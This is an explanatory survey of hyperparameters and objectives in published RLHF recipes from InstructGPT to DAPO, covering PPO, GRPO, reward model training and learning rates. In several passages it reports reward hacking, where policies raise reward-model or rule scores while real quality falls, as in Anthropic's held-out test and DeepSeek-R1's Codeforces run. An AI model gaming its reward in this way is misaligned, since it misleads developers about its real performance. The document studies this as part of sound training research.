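# Hyperparameter settings in published RLHF recipes, from InstructGPT to 2025

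## How an RLHF run works and which numbers have to be set

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores given to its own answers. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring system gives each response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text summaries. It became the usual way to finish training a chat assistant after OpenAI built InstructGPT, the family of models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Human labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

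People running RLHF have to choose a dozen or so numbers, called hyperparameters, that control how much each update changes the model's weights, how many responses the model writes between updates, and how far it may move from its starting point. Together with the algorithm and the data, these settings make up a recipe. A published algorithm can be hard to reproduce without them. *DAPO* (2025) reports that when a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran DeepSeek's algorithm on a 32-billion-parameter model, the result scored 30 points on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details, and reached 50 after changing both the settings and parts of the algorithm.

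### The networks in a run

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used the reward model's scores to train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. Later recipes add stages, and a few drop some. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) skipped fine-tuning and began reinforcement learning directly on a base model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text.

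A run in the InstructGPT style involves four networks. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, and training discourages the policy from drifting from it. The reward model scores finished responses. The value model, also called the critic, estimates partway through a response how much reward is still to come.

The policy is the only network that an RLHF run must have. For the reinforcement learning in *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used three networks, because a rule did the scoring instead of a reward model. The DAPO team also removed the critic and the reference model, leaving only the policy. Removing a network means there are fewer hyperparameters to set, so a short list of settings in a 2025 paper can be complete.

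### One iteration

An iteration begins with the rollout, in which the training program draws prompts from a dataset and has the policy generate one or more responses to each. The policy generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities.

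The sampling temperature rescales the token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a lower one favors the likelier tokens, which makes responses to the same prompt more alike. The length limit is the number of tokens after which the program cuts off an unfinished response. The group size is the number of responses per prompt. All the responses from one sampling phase make up the rollout batch. Some papers count its size in prompts and others in responses, so a phase with 64 prompts and 8 responses to each could be reported as a batch of 64 or 512.

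A reward model or a rule then gives each response a reward. In many recipes, the reference model also processes the text, so that the program can compare the probabilities that it and the model being trained give to the same tokens.

The program then turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response, or a single token in it, did than expected. The raw reward is a poor measure of this because a reward of 0.7 is high for a prompt whose responses usually get 0.3 but low for one whose responses usually get 0.9.

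Finally, the program updates the policy. It splits the rollout batch into minibatches and changes the weights once for each, raising the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowering it for tokens with negative advantages. The learning rate scales each change. One pass over the rollout batch is an inner epoch, and a recipe may use more than one. The program then discards the responses, and the cycle starts again with the updated policy generating new ones. Runs last from a few hundred iterations to several thousand.

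In practice the steps overlap. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) checks answers by rule while other parts of the system are still generating and scoring text, because running a program against its test cases takes time. Ai2 ran generation and training at the same time on separate processors, and always trained the policy on the second-latest batch of responses. The policy is therefore often slightly newer than the version that generated its training data.

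RLHF is simpler than most reinforcement learning. A robot's action changes its surroundings, and its next decision depends on the result. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard setup for language models treats a whole response as one action, rewards it as a whole, and assumes it has no influence on the next prompt. But unlike a robot starting from random weights, the language model is already capable when the run begins, so careless optimization can destroy abilities that were expensive to train. The reference model is there mainly to prevent this.

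### The PPO objective

Most of the recipes use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or a descendant of it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a way to reuse data. Older policy-gradient methods made one update per sample. Making several updates on the same sample would require less data, but it often changed the policy so much that its performance collapsed. On seven simulated robot tasks, an objective that didn't limit how much the policy could change averaged −0.39 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, largely because it failed badly on one task.

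PPO restrains the update by looking at how much the probability of each token has changed since the rollout. In notation adapted from the one that DeepSeek used for language models in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the policy maximizes

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_t\mid s_t)}$$

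The symbols mean the following.

- $o$ is a response to a prompt, $|o|$ tokens long. $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ stands for the prompt plus the tokens before that position.
- $\theta$ denotes the current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the weights that wrote the response. $\pi_\theta(o_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $o_t$ at that point.
- $\rho_t$ is the ratio of new to old probability, equal to 1 before the first update.
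- $A_t$ is the advantage of the token.
- $\varepsilon$ is the clip range. The clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ by $1-\varepsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ by $1+\varepsilon$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.36, a ratio of 1.2, because the clipped term is constant beyond that. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.24. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the gradient still corrects moves in the wrong direction. If the advantage is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.21, the unclipped term is smaller, and the next update pushes the probability back up.

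Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio outside the clip range, but the ratio can still leave the range when updates made for other tokens change the weights they share. The effect of the clip range also depends on the batch settings. If a recipe makes a single update per rollout, the new and old policies are identical when that update is computed, so every ratio is 1 and $\varepsilon$ has no effect.

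The advantage $A_t$ brings in more settings. PPO normally computes it by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which starts from the critic's error at each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, and $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later reward count for less. Language-model recipes usually set $\gamma$ to 1 because they treat the response as a single action.

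The remaining setting, $\lambda$, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is just $\delta_t$, the change in the critic's forecast from one token to the next plus any reward at that token. When $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the advantage is the total reward that followed minus $V(s_t)$, and the critic serves only as a baseline. For values of $\lambda$ in between, the error at the final token, which includes the score, has a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^k$ in the advantage of a token $k$ positions earlier. For early tokens, this weight shrinks quickly as responses get longer.

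After each rollout, the program also trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed, usually with a separate learning rate. If the critic shares parameters with the policy, the program combines their losses into one objective, and the relative weight of the two losses becomes another setting.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model enters PPO through the reward:

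$$r_t=r_\varphi(s_t,o_t)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid s_t)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score, which is usually added only at the last token. The second applies at every token, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over responses sampled from the policy, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started, which limits how much it can change to increase reward.

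Ouyang and colleagues also use $\gamma$ in their objective, but as the weight on an extra term that kept InstructGPT training on ordinary text prediction during the run. It is unrelated to the discount factor.

### The GRPO objective

A critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to predict, at every token, a reward that arrives only at the end of the response. DeepSeek later added that long chains of reasoning make this prediction harder, because a model may revise or contradict its early steps, so a partial response is weak evidence about the final answer.

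Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, replaces the critic with a comparison. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In this formula $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $G$ is the group size. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If two of four responses earn 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one of the four earns 1, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt.

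The objective keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_{i,t}\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

$L_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, which is $n_i$ tokens long. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio as in PPO, and both probabilities in $D_{i,t}$ refer to token $t$ of response $i$. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence and is never negative. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of a whole response where the original uses the probabilities of single tokens, and it does not divide by length.

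Unlike PPO, GRPO has no $\gamma$, $\lambda$ or critic learning rate, and its advantage calculation depends on the group size. PPO recipes can also draw many responses per prompt, as Hu and colleagues do, but they use the critic to calculate each response's advantage.

Moving the penalty changes how strongly a given $\beta$ restrains the model, so values used in PPO and GRPO are not directly comparable. In PPO the penalties add up over the tokens of a response, so a longer response tends to incur a larger total penalty. DeepSeek's researchers think this may discourage long responses, which would be a drawback when the aim is extended reasoning. GRPO in its original form averages the penalty over the response.

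### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Neither objective depends on where the reward comes from, and the source has changed more than the algorithms have. In the early recipes it was human preference. People compare responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), states the link between scores and preferences as

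$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

where $P(A\succ B)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers response $A$ to response $B$, and $r$ is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance. Only differences carry meaning, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

A reward model trained on human comparisons can score anything people can judge, including tone and tact. Its weakness is that the policy is optimized for predicted human judgments rather than actual ones. Anthropic measured the problem by splitting its comparison data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies against one reward model and graded them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the held-out model later gave lower scores, so part of the apparent progress came from errors in the first model. The test probably understates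 the effect, since two reward models trained on similar data will share some mistakes. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) uses the usual term, reward hacking, for getting high scores from the reward model but low ones from human evaluators, and gives it as a reason for the KL penalty.

Ai2's *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a setup in which a program checks the response and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. Ai2 used about 30,000 prompts, consisting of school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. It also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward. On the arithmetic problems, the verifiable reward alone worked better, and the added score mostly introduced noise.

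DeepSeek went further with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. It avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing that policies learn to exploit them in long runs and that retraining them takes substantial compute. R1, the successor, also had to be helpful and safe, so DeepSeek added reward models for general prompts, but only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage. It found that more steps against the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

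Rule-based rewards have drawbacks too, most obviously that they need answers a program can check. DeepSeek and Hu et al. both left out mathematical proofs, and the DAPO team had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. A policy can also over-optimize a rule. As Ai2 lowered the KL penalty and let the policy move further from its starting point, the average score across Ai2's full set of tests generally fell, even though the rule always graded the arithmetic correctly. The policy was getting better at what the rule measured at the expense of other things.

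After this shift, "human feedback" also describes the later recipes only loosely. In R1-Zero, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, nobody compares responses during training, and people contribute mainly through the problems and reference answers they wrote earlier. Models can also supply preference data. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3. Both families still share the same training loop and most of the settings.

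### The recipes

The nine recipes below appeared between 2022 and 2025. B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.

| Recipe | Year | Starting model and size | Algorithm | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | GPT-3; 1.3B, 6B, 175B | PPO | Reward model from human rankings |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant | 2022 | Anthropic's own models; seven sizes, 13M to 52B | PPO | Reward model from human comparisons |
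| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Llama 2; 7B, 13B, 34B, 70B | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Two reward models from human comparisons, for helpfulness and safety |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | DeepSeekMath-Instruct; 7B | GRPO | Reward model trained on rule-checked answers |
| *Tulu 3* | 2024 | Llama 3.1, after earlier fine-tuning; 8B, 70B, 405B | PPO | Rules |
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base; 671B, of which 37B active per token | GRPO | Rules |
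| R1, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, after fine-tuning; same size | GRPO | Rules for reasoning, reward models for general prompts |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | Qwen2.5; 32B | Modified GRPO | Rules |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues | 2025 | Qwen2.5; main runs 7B and 32B | PPO | Rules |

Rejection sampling, in the Llama 2 row, means generating several responses, keeping the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tuning on it.

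Both PPO and GRPO have been used with both learned and rule-based rewards. Ai2 and Hu and colleagues used PPO with rules, while DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model. That model falls between the two kinds of reward, because it was a neural network that could be exploited like any other, but its training labels came from checking answers rather than from human preferences. A difference between an InstructGPT setting and an R1-Zero setting may reflect the reward, the algorithm, the size of the model or the length of its responses, and few pairs of runs in the table differ in only one of these. DAPO and the larger Open-Reasoner-Zero run come closest, with the same starting model and similar tasks but different algorithms.

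Lambert describes a newer pattern that spread in 2026, in which a laboratory trains separate specialist models, each with its own extensive reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to imitate them all. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten specialists, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used nine. Other developers use different pipelines, and the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

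## Reward model training settings

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the output layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the weights on a fixed set of comparisons to minimize

$$L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response the labeler chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $r$ the score. The fraction is the same preference probability as in Anthropic's formula. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

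Reward model training has the same kinds of settings as ordinary supervised training, mainly the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and model size. An epoch here is one pass over the whole comparison dataset, not over a rollout batch.

The table includes Ai2's recipe even though its final runs used rule-based rewards. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that supplied the critic's starting weights. The DeepSeek values come from the January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1*.

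| Reward model | Size | Peak learning rate | Schedule | Batch | Epochs | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues | 6B | 9e-6 | Cosine, to 10% of peak | 64 prompts | 1 | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses |
| Helpfulness and safety models in *Llama 2* | Several, up to 70B | 5e-6 at 70B, 1e-5 for the rest | Cosine, to 10% of peak, after warm-up over 3% of steps | 512 pairs | 1 | Mixtures drawn from 2.9 million comparisons |
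| Tülu 3, by Lambert and colleagues | 8B | 3e-6 | Linear | 256, unit not stated | 1 | Ai2's preference data for the 8B model |
| Helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1* | R1's architecture, 671B | 6e-6 | Not stated | 256, unit not stated | 1 | 66,000 pairs |
| Safety model in *DeepSeek-R1* | Not stated | 6e-6 | Not stated | 256, unit not stated | 1 | 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe |

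The highest learning rate is about three times the lowest, although the largest model is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Every reward model was trained for one epoch.

### What a batch of 64 contains

InstructGPT's batch size of 64 prompts is the smallest number in the table, but its batches can hold the most comparisons. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking is a comparison. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a batch would contain 64 × 6 = 384 comparisons if every prompt had four responses, and 64 × 36 = 2,304 if every prompt had nine. OpenAI dropped ties, so the real number could be lower.

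OpenAI counted batch size in prompts because it kept all the comparisons from a prompt in the same batch. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass over the shuffled data could use the same response in eight separate updates. Keeping a prompt's comparisons together limited each response to one update per epoch, which stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out data. Training also took less compute, since the network had to process each response only once. The loss for each prompt is an average over its comparisons, so a prompt with 36 comparisons counts no more than a prompt with 6.

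The number of comparisons overstates how large InstructGPT's batches were, because 36 comparisons among nine responses contain much less independent information than 36 comparisons between separate pairs. Counting responses is a fairer measure, and InstructGPT's batches held between 256 and 576. Meta's annotators chose between two responses at a time, so a Llama 2 batch held 1,024 responses. DeepSeek also compared two responses per query, so if its batch size of 256 refers to pairs, a batch for its helpfulness model held 512 responses, which is within InstructGPT's range. DeepSeek's safety model was trained on single responses instead of pairs, so its batches probably held 256.

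The number of updates in an epoch also varies widely. Dividing dataset size by batch size gives about 519 updates for InstructGPT and about 258 for R1's helpfulness model. For a Llama 2 reward model, one pass over every available comparison would have taken about 5,700 updates.

### Learning rate and loss

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward model performed similarly when they raised or lowered the learning rate by up to 50 percent or varied its schedule. That range, 4.5e-6 to 1.35e-5, includes both Llama 2 rates and R1's 6e-6 and excludes only Ai2's 3e-6, so the differences between the published rates may matter little. But OpenAI tested a 6B model with its own data and batch size, and a safe rate for that model could be too high for one a hundred times larger.

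Meta halved the learning rate for its 70B model and did not explain why. It otherwise kept the base model's optimizer settings. *Llama 2* mentions extensive experiments, but these were about which data to mix. Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of safety and public data. It trained the safety model on 90 percent safety data and 10 percent helpfulness data, and found that the helpfulness data helped most on pairs in which both responses were safe.

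Meta also changed the loss. Its annotators rated how much better the chosen response was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure", and Meta used the rating to set a margin $m$:

$$L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c)+m}}$$

With the margin, the chosen response must score $m$ points higher than the rejected one to bring the loss down to 0.69, which is the loss for equal scores when there is no margin. Large margins for clear preferences push the scores of very different responses further apart. Meta found that this made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

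Ai2 may have taken its learning rate of 3e-6 from earlier work without retesting it. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) used 3e-6 for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO, with models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters and four random seeds. Using one rate for all three is convenient, but that rate is not necessarily the best for reward models. Settings also spread through sample code. *DogeRM* (2024), which adds specialist knowledge to reward models, adapted the example script from TRL, an open-source training library, and trained at 1e-5 for one epoch with batches of 32 pairs. Meta used the same rate for its smaller reward models, but with batches of 512 pairs.

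### Why InstructGPT used one 6B reward model

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters against the same 6B reward model. A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the critic. A reward model and a critic of that size would also have made PPO need much more compute. In preliminary experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies, but they give no figures.

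All three InstructGPT policies used the same reward model, which makes it easier to compare policies of different sizes. A difference in their settings cannot be a response to different reward models, and a given KL coefficient is weighed against the same reward in each run. The comparison is still imperfect, because the reward model was more than four times as large as the smallest policy but only about one twenty-ninth the size of the largest. If larger policies are better at finding errors in a fixed reward model, then the reward is less reliable for larger policies.

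InstructGPT reports a learning rate of 9e-6 and a batch size of 64 prompts for a single reward model size, so its settings don't show how to adjust either value for larger models. Anyone training a 70B reward model has to look to Llama 2, which halves the learning rate it uses for smaller models and reports no other adjustment.

The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes starting this reward model from the supervised fine-tuned model, but according to the appendix, the final version started from a 6B GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language datasets. This choice was "mostly for historical reasons". Ouyang and colleagues got similar results from all the starting points they tried, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on the comparison.

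Meta initialized its reward models from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. It reasoned that a reward model without that knowledge might favor hallucinations because it couldn't recognize them as false. Meta also found that larger reward models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and that accuracy was still rising as it added more data. It concluded that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model.

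That conclusion is in tension with OpenAI's finding that a 6B reward model was enough, but the two teams measured different things. Meta's scaling experiments measured accuracy on held-out comparisons, while OpenAI was commenting on the policies that PPO produced. A larger reward model could predict preferences better without producing a noticeably better policy. Lambert and colleagues make a similar point, citing earlier work in which strong reward model benchmark scores did not necessarily lead to better results after PPO.

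Later recipes differed in the size of the reward model relative to the policy. Ai2 released one 8B reward model for its 8B, 70B and 405B policies, and at 405B the gap is larger than InstructGPT's. DeepSeek gave its helpfulness reward model the same architecture as R1. Ai2's choice carried less risk because its reward model's scores were not used in the final reward.

### Is one epoch a finding or a custom?

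Ouyang et al. found that InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfit when trained for more than one epoch, with an obvious deterioration in validation loss. Changing the learning rate had a much smaller effect. Noisy labels are a plausible cause of the overfitting. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so many labels reflect one person's taste or a nearly arbitrary choice. The model can mostly learn what the labels have in common on the first pass, but on later passes it can lower its training loss further by memorizing individual judgments.

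The test measured only validation loss, not the quality of the resulting policy, and the two can disagree. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's models also overfitted by validation loss after one epoch, but further training improved both their reward scores and their human ratings, and OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs. It does not report training a policy against a reward model trained for two epochs. Such a disagreement is less likely for a reward model, since PPO relies directly on its predictions, but the experiment would have been worth reporting.

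Meta also gives a reason, reporting in *Llama 2* that longer training could lead to overfitting in its earlier experiments. It does not say how much longer the training was, which model size it used, or how much accuracy fell. Still, the finding is useful independent support, because Meta's dataset was far larger than OpenAI's and Meta collected most of its comparisons one pair at a time.

Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 trained their reward model once and did not tune its settings, including the number of epochs, partly because repeated rounds of reward modeling and PPO were expensive. They did most of their preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a reward model. The DPO loss has the same general form as a reward model's loss but uses the policy's own probabilities instead of reward scores.

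In the DPO experiments, one epoch on a public preference dataset gave an average benchmark score of 57.3, and three epochs with otherwise equal settings gave 53.4. The model scored 55.7 before this training, so three epochs made it worse. But three epochs at one-fifth of the learning rate gave 56.1. This suggests that much of the damage came from the total amount of training, not just from repeating the data. These are single results for a related method, so they support the one-epoch rule for reward models only indirectly.

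DeepSeek gives no reason for using one epoch, and the earlier findings may not apply to its data. It used DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times, randomizing the order of the responses, and kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. It also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. These labels should be less noisy than single human judgments, so a second epoch would be safer. But a 671B model trained on only 66,000 pairs has far more capacity to memorize them than InstructGPT's reward model had.

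By then people were teaching the rule. Lecture slides from a Stanford course on Llama 2's reward models include the advice not to make repeated passes over the data, because reward models easily overfit. This is reasonable general advice, since OpenAI and Meta both ran into the problem. It does not establish that one epoch is best for every dataset, or that a reward model trained for one epoch is safe to optimize against. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model for one epoch, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes a run in which the policy's reward kept rising while its performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

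## Learning rates, schedules and optimizer settings

In runs that train all of the policy's weights, the stated learning rates range from 1e-7 to 1e-5, and most are between 1e-6 and 3e-6. Developers usually use a lower learning rate for the policy than for the reward model. Meta's policy rate is a fifth to a tenth of its reward model rates, Ai2's rate for its 8B policy is a tenth, and DeepSeek's is half. Anthropic set both rates to the same fraction of the pretraining rate.

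### What a learning rate of 1e-6 means

The recipes that name an optimizer use Adam or a variant of it called AdamW. For a weight $w$ whose gradient in the current update is $g$, and leaving out a correction that matters only early in a run, Adam computes

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v$ is a running average of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly past values lose weight in these averages, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The letters $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ also denote the KL coefficient and the clip range, which are unrelated to these constants.

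Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about $\eta$ per update, whether the gradient is large or small. Multiplying every reward by ten would barely change the steps, so it makes some sense to compare learning rates across recipes whose rewards are on different scales. At a rate of 1e-6, a typical weight moves by at most about a millionth per update.

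Weight updates as small as 1e-6 can be lost to rounding. OpenAI stored InstructGPT's weights as 16-bit numbers, which are about 7.6e-6 apart near 0.01, so adding 1e-6 to a weight of that size would leave it unchanged. OpenAI also kept 32-bit master copies of the weights, in which small changes can accumulate.

### The reported rates

The table includes AlpacaFarm, a framework for testing training methods with language models in place of human annotators. The table has a separate column for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with about a dozen alternatives on mathematics problems. DeepSeekMath and Open-Reasoner-Zero are not in the comparison. A dash means that the recipe's main list of reinforcement learning settings doesn't include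 a value for that entry.

| Recipe | Policy rate, all weights | Policy rate, LoRA | Critic rate | Warm-up | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Final rates not stated; see the scan below | | 9e-6; 5e-6 with the 175B policy | First 10 iterations, starting at a tenth of the peak | Constant |
| Anthropic's assistant | 0.01 × pretraining rate | | – | First 25,000 samples, in robustness studies | Halved every 100,000 samples, in the "online" run |
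| *Llama 2* | 1e-6 at every size | | – | – | Constant |
| AlpacaFarm | 1e-5 | | – | – | Decay to zero |
| Tülu 3 | 3e-7 at 8B; 1e-7 at 70B and 405B | | No separate rate; loss weight 0.1 | None at 8B and 405B; first 10% of the run at 70B | Linear |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 3e-6 for R1-Zero and R1's first stage | | No critic | – | – |
| DAPO | 1e-6 | | No critic | First 20 rollouts | Constant |
| Yin and colleagues | | 1e-5 | No critic | None | Constant |

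### InstructGPT's scan

OpenAI's learning rate search is the most detailed of these. For the 1.3B and 6B policies, Ouyang and colleagues tried rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with and without the extra term that kept the policy training on ordinary text. Every run with a rate above 8.05e-6 diverged without that term, and adding it made results less sensitive to the rate. For the 175B policy, limited compute allowed only two rates, 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6.

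The paper doesn't list the rates in between, but the ones it gives fit a grid of seven, each about 1.47 times the one before. On that grid, 3.74e-6 is the second rate and 8.05e-6 the fourth, so runs at the three highest would have diverged. The fifth rate would be about 1.18e-5, so the limit of stability lies between 8.05e-6 and 1.18e-5.

The ordinary-text term may have helped partly through its interaction with Adam. OpenAI multiplied the term's gradient by 27.8 and added it to the PPO gradient before each update. Adam limits the size of the combined step, so a large text gradient reduces how far the reward can move the weights. If so, the same learning rate produces smaller reward-driven changes with this term than without it. None of the later recipes in the table uses the term.

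OpenAI then had people rate the models on a seven-point scale and released the checkpoints with the highest ratings. The paper plots the ratings against the learning rate but does not state which rate produced each final policy. At 175B, it must be one of the two rates OpenAI tried. For the smaller policies, it could be anywhere in a tenfold range. The divergence limit doesn't narrow that range because the released models were trained with the text term.

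The scan also has no runs below 2.55e-6. Meta, Ai2 and the DAPO team all trained at lower rates, so OpenAI's results can't show whether those rates are better or just slower. At 175B, the lower of the two rates was the lowest in the scan, and the best rate may have been even lower.

### How the other teams chose

Anthropic reports that it settled on a learning rate of 0.01 times the pretraining rate after a variety of hyperparameter scans, but it gives no scores for the alternatives. The pretraining rates are in an earlier Anthropic paper. A pretraining rate of 1e-3 would give AlpacaFarm's 1e-5, 3e-4 would give R1's 3e-6, and 1e-4 would give DAPO's 1e-6. Developers commonly pretrain large models at around 1e-4, which would put the learning rate for Anthropic's largest policies close to DAPO's.

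Anthropic set each policy's learning rate as a fixed ratio of its pretraining rate. Developers usually pretrain smaller models at higher rates, so Anthropic's 13M policy probably had a considerably higher learning rate than its 52B policy. Anthropic found that its smaller policies were harder to keep stable and suspected that their responses were too unlike the 52B responses on which it had trained the reward models. Higher learning rates could also have contributed to the instability.

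AlpacaFarm had a tight compute budget, which favors a high learning rate, and tuned its settings for stability and fast convergence. Its rate of 1e-5 is above 8.05e-6, the highest at which OpenAI's runs without pretraining text mixed in stayed stable. But AlpacaFarm also lowered the rate to zero over the run, clipped large gradients, and averaged each gradient over four times as many responses as OpenAI did. Performance typically peaked very early, when the rate was still close to its maximum.

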